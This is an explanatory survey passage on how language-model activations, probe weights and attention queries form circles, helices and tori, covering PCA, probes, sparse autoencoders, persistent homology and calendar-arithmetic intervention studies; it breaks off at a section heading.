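# Circles, helices, tori and other low-dimensional shapes in language-model representations

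## Activations, probes and attention scores as geometric spaces

A large language model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, treat each list as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. For some concepts, the points form a recognisable shape. The twelve months lie near a circle in several models, whole numbers lie near a helix, and researchers have also reported spheres and tori (doughnut-shaped surfaces). Such a shape is called a *feature manifold*, a low-dimensional curve or surface along which the values of one concept are arranged. Researchers disagree about how much models use these shapes in their computations. The question is difficult partly because a shape can appear in several different spaces, and what a circle shows about a model depends on which space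 it is in.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each. In a transformer, the usual design, a stack of layers then revises these vectors. Most later work follows the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), in which each token has a running vector called the *residual stream*. Every layer applies a linear map to this vector, computes an update from the result, and adds the update back to the vector. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on each token separately. After the last layer, another linear map turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

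A token's *activation* at a given layer is the vector that the model holds for it there. Activations have hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones; the LLaMA-7B activations that Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) plotted in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* had 4,096. Individual coordinates of the residual stream need not mean anything because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, rotate every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get the same model. Rotation preserves distances and angles, so a circle stays a circle, which makes it more sensible to report shapes than coordinates.

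The layer-10 activation for "March" depends on the preceding text, which attention has already mixed in, so a thousand different sentences ending in "March" give a thousand points. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) measured this scatter for weekdays, using 16-token excerpts of web text that each ended in a weekday. The paper swapped the last word for each of the other six weekdays and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one, which removes any effect the context has on all weekdays alike. Most of the effect of context was a shift of all seven points together. Many plots of months or weekdays show only one average point per word, which makes the picture cleaner but hides how widely each word's activations are scattered.

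### The linear representation hypothesis

The older idea is that models represent concepts as directions. Ning and colleagues trace it to word vectors from 2013, where subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector close to the one for "queen". According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, which generalises this idea to language models, an activation is approximately a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present.

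Researchers state the linear representation hypothesis in stronger and weaker forms. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are), and criticize the weak form as hard to falsify. They also note that the early evidence was less consistent than its reputation suggests. One well-known set of word vectors reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

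Now put the months on a circle. If month $m$ runs from 1 to 12, with $u$ and $v$ two perpendicular unit directions, $c$ the centre and $r$ the radius, the average activation for each month is

$$x_m = c + r\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi m}{12}\right)u + r\sin\left(\tfrac{2\pi m}{12}\right)v.$$

Representing the circular order of the months takes both coordinates, because no single direction can preserve it. Projecting the circle onto $u$ puts December at one end and June at the other, but January lands on top of November, February on October, and so on for five pairs. Numbering the months along a straight line puts December as far from January as possible, even though the two months are adjacent in the calendar.

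Whether these circles refute the linear representation hypothesis depends partly on how it is worded. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which reports circles of months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, splits the hypothesis into two claims: that every representation lies along a line, and that an activation is a sparse sum of such representations. The paper disputes only the first. Chris Olah makes a similar distinction in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) and argues that the additive part is the one that matters. On his account, a circle can still count as linear, provided that it adds to other features without interfering and that stretching a vector changes how intense the month is while turning it changes which month it is. Lee, Canby and colleagues nevertheless list the circles as counterexamples to the strong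 form of the hypothesis. Each reading is correct for its own version. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes roughly this complaint, that the name covers a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

The months might be represented by twelve separate directions that happen to lie in a plane, rather than by points on one continuous object. Olah suggests using continuity to tell these cases apart. If the representation of "midnight on Tuesday" sits between those of Tuesday and Wednesday, a continuous object is the more natural description.

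### Tools for finding and testing shapes

A 4,096-dimensional space can't be plotted directly, so most pictures start with *principal component analysis* (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which a cloud of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The points can then be plotted along the first two or three directions. A direction with large variance is not necessarily important. Ning and colleagues found that the first token of a sequence has an activation far longer than the others, and a few such outliers can dominate the plot. Engels and colleagues display their weekday circle on the second and third components. Olah cautions against dismissing the later components as noise when the early ones show a clean circle, because the later ones may help keep neighbouring values apart.

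A *linear probe* is a linear map that a researcher trains to predict a chosen quantity from activations, rather than to capture their variance. A probe for the months would have twelve weight vectors $w_1,\dots,w_{12}$ and would predict, for an activation $x$, the month $m$ with the highest score $w_m \cdot x$. High accuracy on new examples shows that the information is present in linear form, but low accuracy may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong quantity. Lee, Canby and colleagues describe a model that learned the board game Othello from move records. Linear probes on its activations classified stones as black or white with 62–75% accuracy, and as "mine" or "yours" with 99% accuracy.

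A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Engels and colleagues give, training minimises

$$\|x - D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)\|_0 .$$

The matrix $E$ turns the activation into a longer list of numbers, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the columns of $D$ are the dictionary directions used to rebuild $x$. The last term counts the directions in use, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily each one is penalized. In practice, a smoother penalty replaces the count to make training possible. This method assumes that features are single directions. When a feature is a circle, the method tends to spread many dictionary entries around it, and no single entry represents the whole circle.

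All three methods describe what is in an activation. To test whether the rest of the model depends on it, researchers make an *intervention*, a change to activations during a run. *Patching* copies part of an activation from one run into another. For example, researchers can copy June's position in the circle's plane into a sentence about January and check whether the model's answer for the following month changes from February to July. *Ablation* deletes a component. *Steering* adds a vector, often the difference between two mean activations, such as July's minus January's.

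Steering in a straight line works badly when the representation is curved. If the months lie on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from January to July is the centre of the circle, where there is no month. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found this problem in Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model long lists of integers drawn from a normal distribution until its predictions matched that distribution, then tried to move the predicted mean from 300 to 500 by steering in a straight line towards 700. The mean moved, but the predicted spread grew far too large. Steering along the curve of the activations kept the spread close to its target.

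### Queries, keys and the attention score

The attention part of a layer consists of many *heads* working in parallel. Each head computes a *query* for the token it is updating and a *key* for every token it may draw on, using two weight matrices of its own:

$$q = W_Q x_q, \qquad k = W_K x_k,$$

where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the activations at the two tokens. The score is their dot product,

$$s = q^T k = x_q^T W_Q^T W_K x_k .$$

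The head divides the scores by the square root of its dimension and applies a softmax to get positive weights that add up to one. These weights set how much information flows from each token. The expression for $s$ is a *bilinear form*, meaning that it is linear in each activation when the other is held fixed. Queries and keys are short, often 64 or 128 numbers according to Elhage and colleagues, so the large matrix $W_Q^T W_K$ has rank 128 at most. Nearly all directions of the residual stream therefore have no effect on a given head's scores.

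Suppose, for illustration, that a head attends from each month to the month before. If the months lie on a circle around the origin, a 30-degree rotation inside $W_Q^T W_K$ is enough. The score is then proportional to $\cos(\theta_q - \theta_k - 30^\circ)$, where $\theta_q$ and $\theta_k$ are the angles of the query and key months. April, at 120 degrees, therefore scores highest with March, at 90 degrees.

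Most current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys according to the positions of their tokens. The attention score therefore depends on position as well as on the two activations, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) note in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

### Where a circle of months could be

A reported circle of months may be a plot of any of three things. The first is the activations, with many points per month. The second is the set of probe weight vectors, exactly one per month, which lie in *probe space*. The third is the queries and keys of a single attention head, which form two clouds in a much smaller space, the *query-key (QK) space*, that differs from head to head. The three are not guaranteed to show the same shape, but in an ideal case they do. If the activations are evenly spaced on a circle, the probe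 weights are evenly spaced too, by symmetry, and if the head preserves the circle's plane, the circle also appears in its queries and keys.

Probe weights are the easiest to misread because they look like activations and have the same number of dimensions. A weight vector is perpendicular to a boundary between classes. Sarfati and colleagues stress the difference between how a model encodes a value and how a probe can read it out.

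A probe's weights can lie on a curve even when the activations lie on a straight line. Suppose the activations for the months are $x_m = m\,u + v$, with $u$ and $v$ perpendicular unit vectors as before. The weights $w_j = j\,u - \tfrac{1}{2}j^2\,v$ lie on a parabola and classify every month correctly, since the score is $\tfrac{1}{2}m^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(j-m)^2$, which is highest when $j = m$. Twelve weight vectors on a straight line could not do this, because only the two at the ends could ever have the highest score. But if the probe also has a separate constant for each month, a common option in training, the weights $w_j = j\,u$ work, and they lie on a straight line. Because the shape of the weights depends on this setting as well as on the activations, a researcher who finds a curve in probe space still has to show that the activations have one.

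The data can also contribute to the shape seen in probe weights. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) plotted a probe's weight vector for each square of an Othello board and joined neighbouring squares. Probes on a network with random weights gave a jumbled grid, though the paper described even this grid as not looking completely random. Interpreting a shape in probe space therefore requires comparing it with the shape from probes on an untrained network.

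Queries and keys can have a different geometry from the activations because a head computes them with learned linear maps. If $W_Q$ maps the plane containing the circle of months to zero, all twelve months get the same query, even if they form a perfect circle in the residual stream. A head can also place the months on a circle when their activations don't form one. Twelve activations in thousands of dimensions are almost always linearly independent, and a linear map can send twelve linearly independent vectors to any twelve points in a plane, so the months can appear on the circle in any order. Queries and keys can also occupy different regions. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) plotted both for categories such as fruits and animals in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct. The first principal component separated queries from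 keys, and the matching categories lined up only in the second and third.

A head's attention scores also don't fully determine the shape of its queries. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that for any invertible matrix $M$, replacing each query $q$ by $M^T q$ and each key $k$ by $M^{-1}k$ leaves every score the same, because $q^T M M^{-1} k = q^T k$. For example, doubling the queries along one axis of the circle and halving the keys along the same axis turns the query circle into an ellipse without changing the head's behavior. An invertible matrix cannot cut a loop open or merge two months, so a closed loop of queries in calendar order is a property of the head, though its roundness depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. RoPE narrows that choice by restricting which rotations of queries and keys preserve the scores, according to *Same Function,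 Different Gradients* (2026). It still allows a head to scale all its queries up and all its keys down by the same factor, which changes the size of a circle but keeps it round.

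## What counts as a circle, a helix, a torus or a sphere

An ellipse differs from a circle geometrically but is the same shape topologically. Geometry concerns lengths and angles, while topology concerns only what stretching and bending leave unchanged, such as the number of loops. Researchers studying language models use both standards, often without saying which. A formula specifies a shape's geometry, and a short list of whole numbers, its *Betti numbers*, summarises its topology.

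### Formulas and Betti numbers

The Betti number $b_0$ counts a shape's connected pieces, $b_1$ its independent loops, and $b_2$ the voids it encloses. A loop counts only if it cannot shrink to a point without leaving the shape, so a circle has one and a filled disc has none. The table below also gives each shape's *intrinsic dimension*, which is how many numbers are needed to locate a point on it, and how many dimensions its formula uses. The formulas leave out the centre.

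| Shape | Coordinates | Intrinsic dimension | Dimensions taken up | $b_0, b_1, b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | $(r\cos\theta,\ r\sin\theta)$ | 1 | 2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Helix | $(an,\ r\cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{T},\ r\sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{T})$ | 1 | 3 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Disc | $(\rho\cos\theta,\ \rho\sin\theta)$ with $0 \le \rho \le r$ | 2 | 2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Sphere | $(r\cos\phi\cos\lambda,\ r\cos\phi\sin\lambda,\ r\sin\phi)$ | 2 | 3 | 1, 0, 1 |
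| Torus | $(r\cos\alpha,\ r\sin\alpha,\ s\cos\beta,\ s\sin\beta)$ | 2 | 4 | 1, 2, 1 |

A helix has the same Betti numbers as a straight line, because it can be pulled straight without cutting. The claim that numbers lie on a helix is therefore geometric, and supporting it requires evidence of a steady turn with a definite period $T$, not a count of loops. In a *generalised helix*, the number $n$ sets the position on several circles of different periods, as well as the linear coordinate. With $k$ circles, the curve can take up $2k+1$ dimensions, but $n$ alone still locates every point on it.

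Real activations seldom match a row of the table exactly. In the weekday circle of Engels and colleagues, the first principal component measures how strongly the concept is present, and the ring widens as this increases. They suggest that the whole structure is perhaps best thought of as a cone. A cone that includes its tip has no loop, because any ring on it can shrink to a point at the tip. The weekday structure therefore has a loop only if the activations stay away from the tip.

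### Why a picture of a torus can mislead

An ordinary doughnut shape has the topology of a torus but distorts its geometry, because the circle around the hole is shorter on the inside than on the outside. In four dimensions, each of the torus's two angles can have its own plane, which removes the distortion. Any smooth torus in three dimensions has some distortion.

A three-dimensional PCA plot can make a torus look like a tube. If both circles have the same radius and the angles are evenly spread, each of the four coordinates $\cos\alpha$, $\sin\alpha$, $\cos\beta$ and $\sin\beta$ carries a quarter of the variance. No direction then has more variance than another, so the plot drops one more or less arbitrarily. If it drops $\sin\beta$, the points for $\beta$ and $-\beta$ coincide, and the torus appears as a hollow tube with open ends, whose Betti numbers are 1, 1, 0.

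Projecting a shape to two dimensions can remove its holes. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) note that a torus with equal radii flattens into a filled disc when its two cosine coordinates are added together and its two sine coordinates are too. In a small network they trained on modular addition, the first four principal components each explained about 25% of the variance, which was more informative than a two-dimensional plot would have been.

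### Irreducible features

Four coordinates do not have to amount to one four-dimensional feature. They might be two unrelated two-dimensional ones. Engels and colleagues offer a definition to separate these cases. A feature, for them, is a function that assigns a vector to some of the possible inputs, so text produces a cloud of feature vectors with a probability distribution $p$. The feature is *reducible* if one can rotate and shift the cloud so that its coordinates split into two groups, $a$ and $b$, that meet at least one of two conditions. The distribution may be *separable*,

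$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b),$$

in which case knowing $a$ gives no information about $b$. Or it may be a *mixture*,

$$p(a,b) = w\,p(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p(a,b), \qquad 0 < w < 1,$$

in which a share $w$ of the inputs has $b$ exactly zero (that is what $\delta(b)$ stands for) and the two parts do not overlap. Breeds of dog would form a mixture if each had its own direction. Latitude and longitude, as two coordinates of a place, are the example that Engels and colleagues give of a separable pair.

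Since real data never meet such conditions exactly, they also define two measures of degree:

$$S(f) = \min I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\ P\!\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{E[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right).$$

The *separability index* $S$ is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations. The *mixture index* $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of the points that fits into a thin flat band. An irreducible feature has a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$.

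A circle with points spread evenly around it passes the test. Its two coordinates are uncorrelated, but each leaves only two possible values for the other, and this remains true however the circle is rotated. Seven exact points on a circle, one for each weekday, are harder to classify. Strictly, they form a mixture, because a line through any two of them holds two-sevenths of the probability if all weekdays are equally common. Scatter around each point makes this less clear, and Engels and colleagues note that values between the days would lower the mixture index.

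A sphere is also irreducible if the points cover it evenly. The height of a point determines its distance from the axis, and no rotation removes that dependence, even though latitude and longitude may be independent.

A torus is separable under this definition when its angles are independent. Its coordinates already split into two independent groups, $(\cos\alpha, \sin\alpha)$ and $(\cos\beta, \sin\beta)$, so no rotation is needed. The definition therefore treats it as two circular features that are active together, even though the shape is still a torus. Separability depends on how often combinations of angles occur, so the same formula would describe an inseparable feature if some pairs of angles never appeared in text.

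The published scores don't help much with a torus. Engels and colleagues averaged both measures over flat projections onto pairs of consecutive principal components, from 1 and 2 to 4 and 5. If a torus has equal radii, its projection onto the plane of $\cos\alpha$ and $\sin\alpha$ is an irreducible circle, but its projection onto the plane of $\cos\alpha$ and $\cos\beta$ is a separable square. They also acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical. Their appendix describes an alternative based on whether a representation can be split in two without changing the model's answers on a task. They did not adopt it as the main definition because it requires a specific set of prompts, which rules out an unsupervised search.

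### One number on two circles

Suppose a model stores a whole number $n$ on a circle of period 10 and again on a circle of period 5. The angles are

$$\alpha = \frac{2\pi n}{10}, \qquad \beta = \frac{2\pi n}{5} = 2\alpha.$$

The representation is a circle that bends through four dimensions, rather than a torus. Its formula has two circles and four coordinates, like the formula for a torus, but $\alpha$ determines $\beta$. As $n$ goes from 0 to 10, the point travels once around the first circle and twice around the second and returns to its start, tracing a single closed curve with Betti numbers 1, 1, 0. The torus that contains this curve has 50 combinations of positions, and whole numbers occupy only 10 of them.

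The numbers still lie along one curve when more circles are added, as long as every period divides the largest one. For example, periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 allow 10,000 combinations of positions, but the numbers from 0 to 99 reach only 100 of them.

Periods 7 and 12 behave differently because they have no common factor. By the Chinese remainder theorem, each pair of remainders belongs to exactly one number from 0 to 83. For example, 17 is the only number in that range that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 5 when divided by 12. The whole numbers therefore cover all $7 \times 12 = 84$ grid points of the torus.

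The distances between these points confirm that they form a surface. On circles of radius 1, the numbers $n$ and $n+1$ are 1.01 apart, while $n$ and $n+49$ are only 0.52 apart, because adding 49 doesn't change the first angle and moves the second by a twelfth of a turn. Linking close neighbours therefore gives a grid that closes up in both directions, rather than a curve that follows counting order.

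Those 84 points can fairly be called toroidal, with some reservations. If the model also places fractions, so that 3.5 lies halfway between 3 and 4 on each circle, the real numbers still trace only a single closed curve, which winds 12 times around one circle and 7 times around the other. A researcher who tests only the numbers 0 to 20 will see just 21 of the 84 points. If a linear coordinate also records the size of $n$, then 0 and 84 no longer coincide and the curve is a generalised helix. Two periods in a representation therefore give a torus only if the two angles vary independently over the inputs. This happens most easily when there are two separate inputs, such as the two numbers in an addition.

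### Persistent homology

A finite set of points has no loops. The average activations for the seven weekdays are seven separate pieces, with Betti numbers 7, 0, 0, even if they lie exactly on a circle. *Persistent homology* therefore joins points within a growing distance of each other and records which holes last. The usual construction is the *Vietoris–Rips complex*. At scale $r$, it has an edge between any two points at most $r$ apart, a filled triangle wherever all three edges are present, a solid tetrahedron wherever all six edges between four points are present, and so on.

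Take the seven weekdays at equal spacing on a circle of radius 1. Neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, days two steps apart are 1.56 apart, and days three steps apart are 1.95 apart. No two days are further apart than that, so the complex changes only three times:

1. Below 0.87 there are no edges, only seven pieces.
2. At 0.87, seven edges appear and close into a ring. There is now one piece and one loop.
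3. At 1.56, each day gains an edge to the day after next, and seven triangles fill in. They form a band with an open middle, so the loop survives.
4. At 1.95, every possible edge is present, everything fills in, and the loop disappears.

The loop's *persistence* is the difference between the scale at which it fills in and the scale at which it forms, $1.95 - 0.87 = 1.08$. If the seven days were instead represented by seven perpendicular vectors of equal length, all the distances between them would be equal, so every edge would appear at once and no loop would form.

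Irregularly spaced points also produce accidental loops. *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (Damrich, Berens and Kobak, 2023) illustrates this with ten noisy points from a circle. A small accidental loop forms first and soon fills in, while the circle's own loop forms later and lasts much longer. For a shape with $m$ true holes, the paper's score is the drop in persistence from the $m$-th most persistent hole to the next, as a fraction of the $m$-th hole's persistence. A score near 1 means that the $m$ most persistent holes last much longer than any others.

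Even a clear loop in only seven points, one for each day of the week, leaves much about the representation uncertain. Persistent homology uses the distances between points and ignores their labels, so a ring of days in scrambled order gives the same result as one in calendar order. A researcher has to check the order separately.

Small samples can also produce holes that the underlying shape lacks. When six points are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1 and $r$ passes 1.73, each point has an edge to every other point except the one opposite. The eight filled triangles are the faces of an octahedron, which encloses a void. Until $r$ reaches 2, the Betti numbers are 1, 0, 1, the same as for a sphere.

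This also happens with more than six points. *The Vietoris-Rips complexes of a circle* (Adamaszek and Adams, 2015) proves that, as $r$ grows, the complex of an entire circle takes on the topology of a circle, then of a three-dimensional sphere, then of a five-dimensional one and so on, until no holes remain. For finite random samples, the possible outcomes also include separate points and clusters of even-dimensional spheres, according to *Homotopy distributions for Vietoris-Rips complexes of random circle samples* (2026). *Vietoris-Rips Complexes of Regular Polygons* (2018) constructs arbitrarily dense samples of a polygon's outline that still produce such clusters, and warns that switching from straight-line distance to distance along the outline can change the result greatly.

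Persistent homology can also miss real holes. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied it to clouds of 3,481 points from their networks and often got the Betti numbers of a disc for the final outputs. In every case they checked by hand, the output was a ring whose hole was too small for the method to detect.

Noise is probably the bigger problem for language models. Damrich and colleagues took 1,000 points from a circle of radius 1, placed them in 50 dimensions and added random noise to every coordinate. With straight-line distances, the detection score fell to zero when the noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.2. At a standard deviation of 0.25, two noisy copies of the same point are typically 2.5 apart, more than the circle's diameter, while two points from opposite sides are only about 3.2 apart. When all distances are this similar, the method can no longer detect the hole in the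 middle of the circle. In 4,096 dimensions, noise with one-ninth the standard deviation would have the same effect if it were spread evenly across the coordinates. Averaging the activations for each word reduces noise but leaves only seven or twelve points, and reducing the dimensions with PCA first can flatten a torus.

Damrich and colleagues propose changing the distance instead. They link each point to its nearest neighbours and measure how long a random walk along the links takes to get from one point to another and back. With a correction for large networks of links, this distance (the *effective resistance*) recovered the noisy circle where the straight-line distance failed. On a torus, it did no better than the straight-line distance with 1,000 points, and did better only with denser sampling. A torus is a surface, which takes many more points to cover than a curve does.

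Voids also take a lot of computation to find, which can grow with the ninth power of the number of points, compared with the sixth power for loops. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026), for example, computes only pieces and loops for its language-model activations. Pieces and loops alone cannot establish a torus, because a figure eight also has two loops but no void.

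A torus has two loops and one void, but Cormier (2026) uses the term loosely. In the self-published report *The Toroidal Geometry of LLM Representations*, Cormier claims to detect "toroidal topology" in every layer of Qwen 2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with 23 to 37 loops per layer. The embedding layer had 32 loops and 8 voids, the middle layer 37 and 21, and the final layer 25 and 4.

The claim also fails for higher-dimensional tori. A product of $k$ circles has $b_1 = k$ and $b_2 = k(k-1)/2$, so 32 loops would require 496 voids. A collection of separate two-dimensional tori doesn't fit either, because it would have exactly two loops for every void. The counts look more like those of a noisy point cloud when every short-lived loop is included.

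### Do token embeddings lie on a smooth surface?

Each shape so far belongs to a single concept. Many researchers assume the much broader *manifold hypothesis*, that a model's data as a whole lie near a smooth, low-dimensional surface. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this on input embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for its tokens before any layer processes them.

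Robinson and colleagues count how many other tokens lie within a distance $r$ of a given token. On a smooth surface of dimension $d$, the count grows like $r^d$, so a plot of its logarithm against the logarithm of $r$ is a straight line with slope $d$. A significant change of slope is evidence against a smooth surface around that token. They also test a weaker hypothesis, the *fiber bundle* hypothesis, which allows for thickness. A garden hose, for example, is a two-dimensional surface from close up and a one-dimensional line from further away, so the slope may fall as $r$ grows. Only a significant rise in slope is evidence against this hypothesis.

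| Model | Tokens | Rejections, smooth surface | Rejections, fiber bundle (small radius / larger radius) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 |

Only about one token in 700 to 1,000 fails the first test. Robinson and colleagues' reported p-values account for multiple testing, which matters because an uncorrected test at their significance level of 0.001 would flag about 50 of GPT-2's tokens by chance alone. Their second argument doesn't depend on individual rejections. A connected smooth surface has the same dimension everywhere, but the dimension estimates for the middle half of Mistral's tokens range from 9 to 220 at small radii.

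A rejection means that the embeddings near a token either have a corner or crossing, or curve very sharply, but the test does not distinguish between these cases. A non-rejection does not support any conclusion. Some tokens that fail the fiber bundle test have two roles. For example, "affect" and "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb. Robinson and colleagues suggest that multiple meanings may cause the irregularities.

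These results are compatible with a smooth circle of months. Two smooth circles that cross at a point do not together form a smooth curve, and a word like "May", which is both a month and a verb, could in principle sit at such a crossing. The test also covers the input embeddings of the whole vocabulary, whereas reported circles usually come from a few selected directions in later layers. Robinson and colleagues do prove that, under certain conditions on dimension and context length, irregularities in the embeddings carry through to the output of almost any transformer, but that theorem also concerns the token space as a whole. The test could not be run on the months alone, because twelve points are far too few to estimate a slope around each. The rejections do undermine any argument that a concept must lie on a smooth curve because embeddings in general do, so the evidence for a circle of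 months has to come from the months themselves.

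## Circles and helices for weekdays, months and numbers

Engels and colleagues (2024) reported that language models place weekdays and months on circles, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) fitted whole numbers with a generalised helix and described addition as turning it. Other researchers had already found a helix in GPT-2's token-position vectors and periodic components in a fine-tuned GPT-2's representations of numbers. The studies of calendar circles and number helices went further than this earlier work by changing the shapes during a run and measuring the effect on the model's answers.

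### Searching for features with more than one dimension

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for any feature that needs more than one dimension, not just calendar features. An autoencoder tends to spread many directions around a circle, because with only two, both would have to be active at nearly every point, which the training penalty discourages. These directions are close together in angle, so clustering an autoencoder's directions by angle should group those that belong to the same circle. On artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes, this method recovered both circles almost exactly.

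For GPT-2 small, they took about 25,000 directions from an existing autoencoder at layer 7 and sorted them into 1,000 clusters. For Mistral 7B, they trained their own autoencoders, each with 65,536 directions, on more than a billion tokens. At layer 8, they linked every direction to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster, which gave roughly 2,700.

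Next, they isolated what a single cluster represents. They ran activations through the autoencoder, set every direction outside the cluster to zero, and rebuilt the activations from what was left. They plotted the results with PCA and inspected the plots by eye, about 500 for GPT-2 and 2,000 for Mistral.

In GPT-2, the clusters for weekdays, months and years of the 20th century each showed a circle in the right order. In Mistral, the search found weekdays and months again but no other clearly irreducible feature. In the Mistral plots, "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

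Engels and colleagues then scored the GPT-2 clusters for irreducibility, using one score for how far each cluster resists being split into independent parts and another for how far it resists being split into parts that never co-occur. Out of 1,000 clusters, weekdays ranked 9th, months 28th and years 15th. When the two scores were combined differently, they ranked 8th, 105th and 12th. The circles had already been found by eye, so the ranks are more a check on the scores than a discovery made with them. Engels and colleagues say they are unsure whether they failed to interpret some of the other high-scoring clusters or whether few such features exist.

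### Why a circle in a PCA plot is weak evidence

A PCA plot of a few class averages can show a perfect circle even when the model uses no circle. Suppose a model gives each weekday its own vector of length 1, where neighbouring days have a dot product of 0.3 and all other pairs are perpendicular. The only circular thing about this arrangement is that adjacent days are slightly more alike. But its first two principal components place the seven days at the corners of a regular heptagon in calendar order. Those two components hold only 51% of the variance, and the plot doesn't show the rest.

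*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) makes this objection with real data. It took Gemini embeddings of the 366 dates of the year and selected 12 of the roughly 131,000 features in a sparse autoencoder. PCA on those features' activations treats the features as perpendicular axes, so it ignores any similarity between their directions. The plot still showed a ring of dates, which came entirely from how the features were active together. On this view, the circle is a by-product of one-dimensional features rather than a feature of its own.

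The calendar order is not an artefact of PCA. *Spokes, not a Ring* computed the shortest closed route through the seven weekday averages in the full activation space, and the route followed calendar order in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. Seven points have 360 possible closed routes, so this result would be unlikely by chance. However, the seven overlapping directions in the example above would also pass this test. *Context Is King* (2026) also replaces inspection with a significance test, for rings that a prompt imposes on the same kinds of concept. Among its eight models, those with a stronger ring were generally better at naming neighbours on it.

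None of this settles whether a model uses the circle, which takes interventions.

### Calendar arithmetic and changes to the circle

Engels and colleagues wrote two sets of prompts whose answers wrap around a cycle. One set used prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", with all seven starting days and durations of one to seven days. The other used prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is", with all twelve starting months and durations of one to twelve months.

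| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 7 weekdays and 12 months right, so GPT-2 cannot do the task, even though it has some of the clearest circles. A model can therefore have a circle without being able to calculate with it. The two larger models do better on this task but fail almost completely when the same problems are written as plain modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

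Engels and colleagues intervened by changing the activation at the token for the starting day or month. They first reduced the activations to their top five principal components and trained a linear probe to map these components onto a unit circle, with the days or months evenly spaced around it.

To change Monday to Thursday, researchers moved the activation to Thursday's position on the weekday circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. Only the activation's two coordinates in that plane then carried information about the day. If the model answered as though the prompt had said Thursday, those coordinates were enough to specify the day. The researchers did this for every prompt and every alternative starting day or month, making 294 changes for weekdays and 1,584 for months.

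In the early layers, the change worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about Thursday. It usually worked better than copying all five principal components, but that comparison is uneven because the five-component patch left the rest of the activation unchanged, and traces of Monday there could still affect the answer. The effect fades at about layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day or month to the last token, so changes at the original token come too late to affect the answer.

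A probe with five inputs can fit seven days so flexibly that it might produce a circle where the activations contain little of one. Engels and colleagues largely avoided this problem in a second experiment. They projected Mistral's layer-8 activations for the weekday prompts into the plane they had found by clustering autoencoder directions, which used no labels and none of these prompts. The weekdays formed a circle there too, and interventions in this plane worked nearly as well as those using the probe. They measured success as the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one, so more negative numbers are better. At layer 8, the ordinary probe reached −2.58 and the autoencoder plane −2.01, which means the new answer was about 13 and 7 times as probable as the original. When they reused both at layer 6, the layer-8 probe no longer worked (0.029), but the autoencoder plane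 did (−2.32).

These results show that the circle's plane is relevant to the model, but not that the model treats the day as an angle. In the example with seven overlapping directions, a later layer that only compared the activation with each day's direction would still pick the right day after such an intervention, though its margin over the next-best day would fall from 0.70 to 0.15.

Engels and colleagues partly tested whether the model uses the angle by moving Mistral's layer-5 activation to a grid of positions inside and outside the circle. The model's answer depended mainly on the new position's angle, not its distance from the centre. However, seven separate day detectors could produce the same pattern. If each responded to the positions closest to its own day's point, and the points were evenly spaced around the circle, the detectors would divide the plane into wedges that meet at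 the centre.

### Positions between the days

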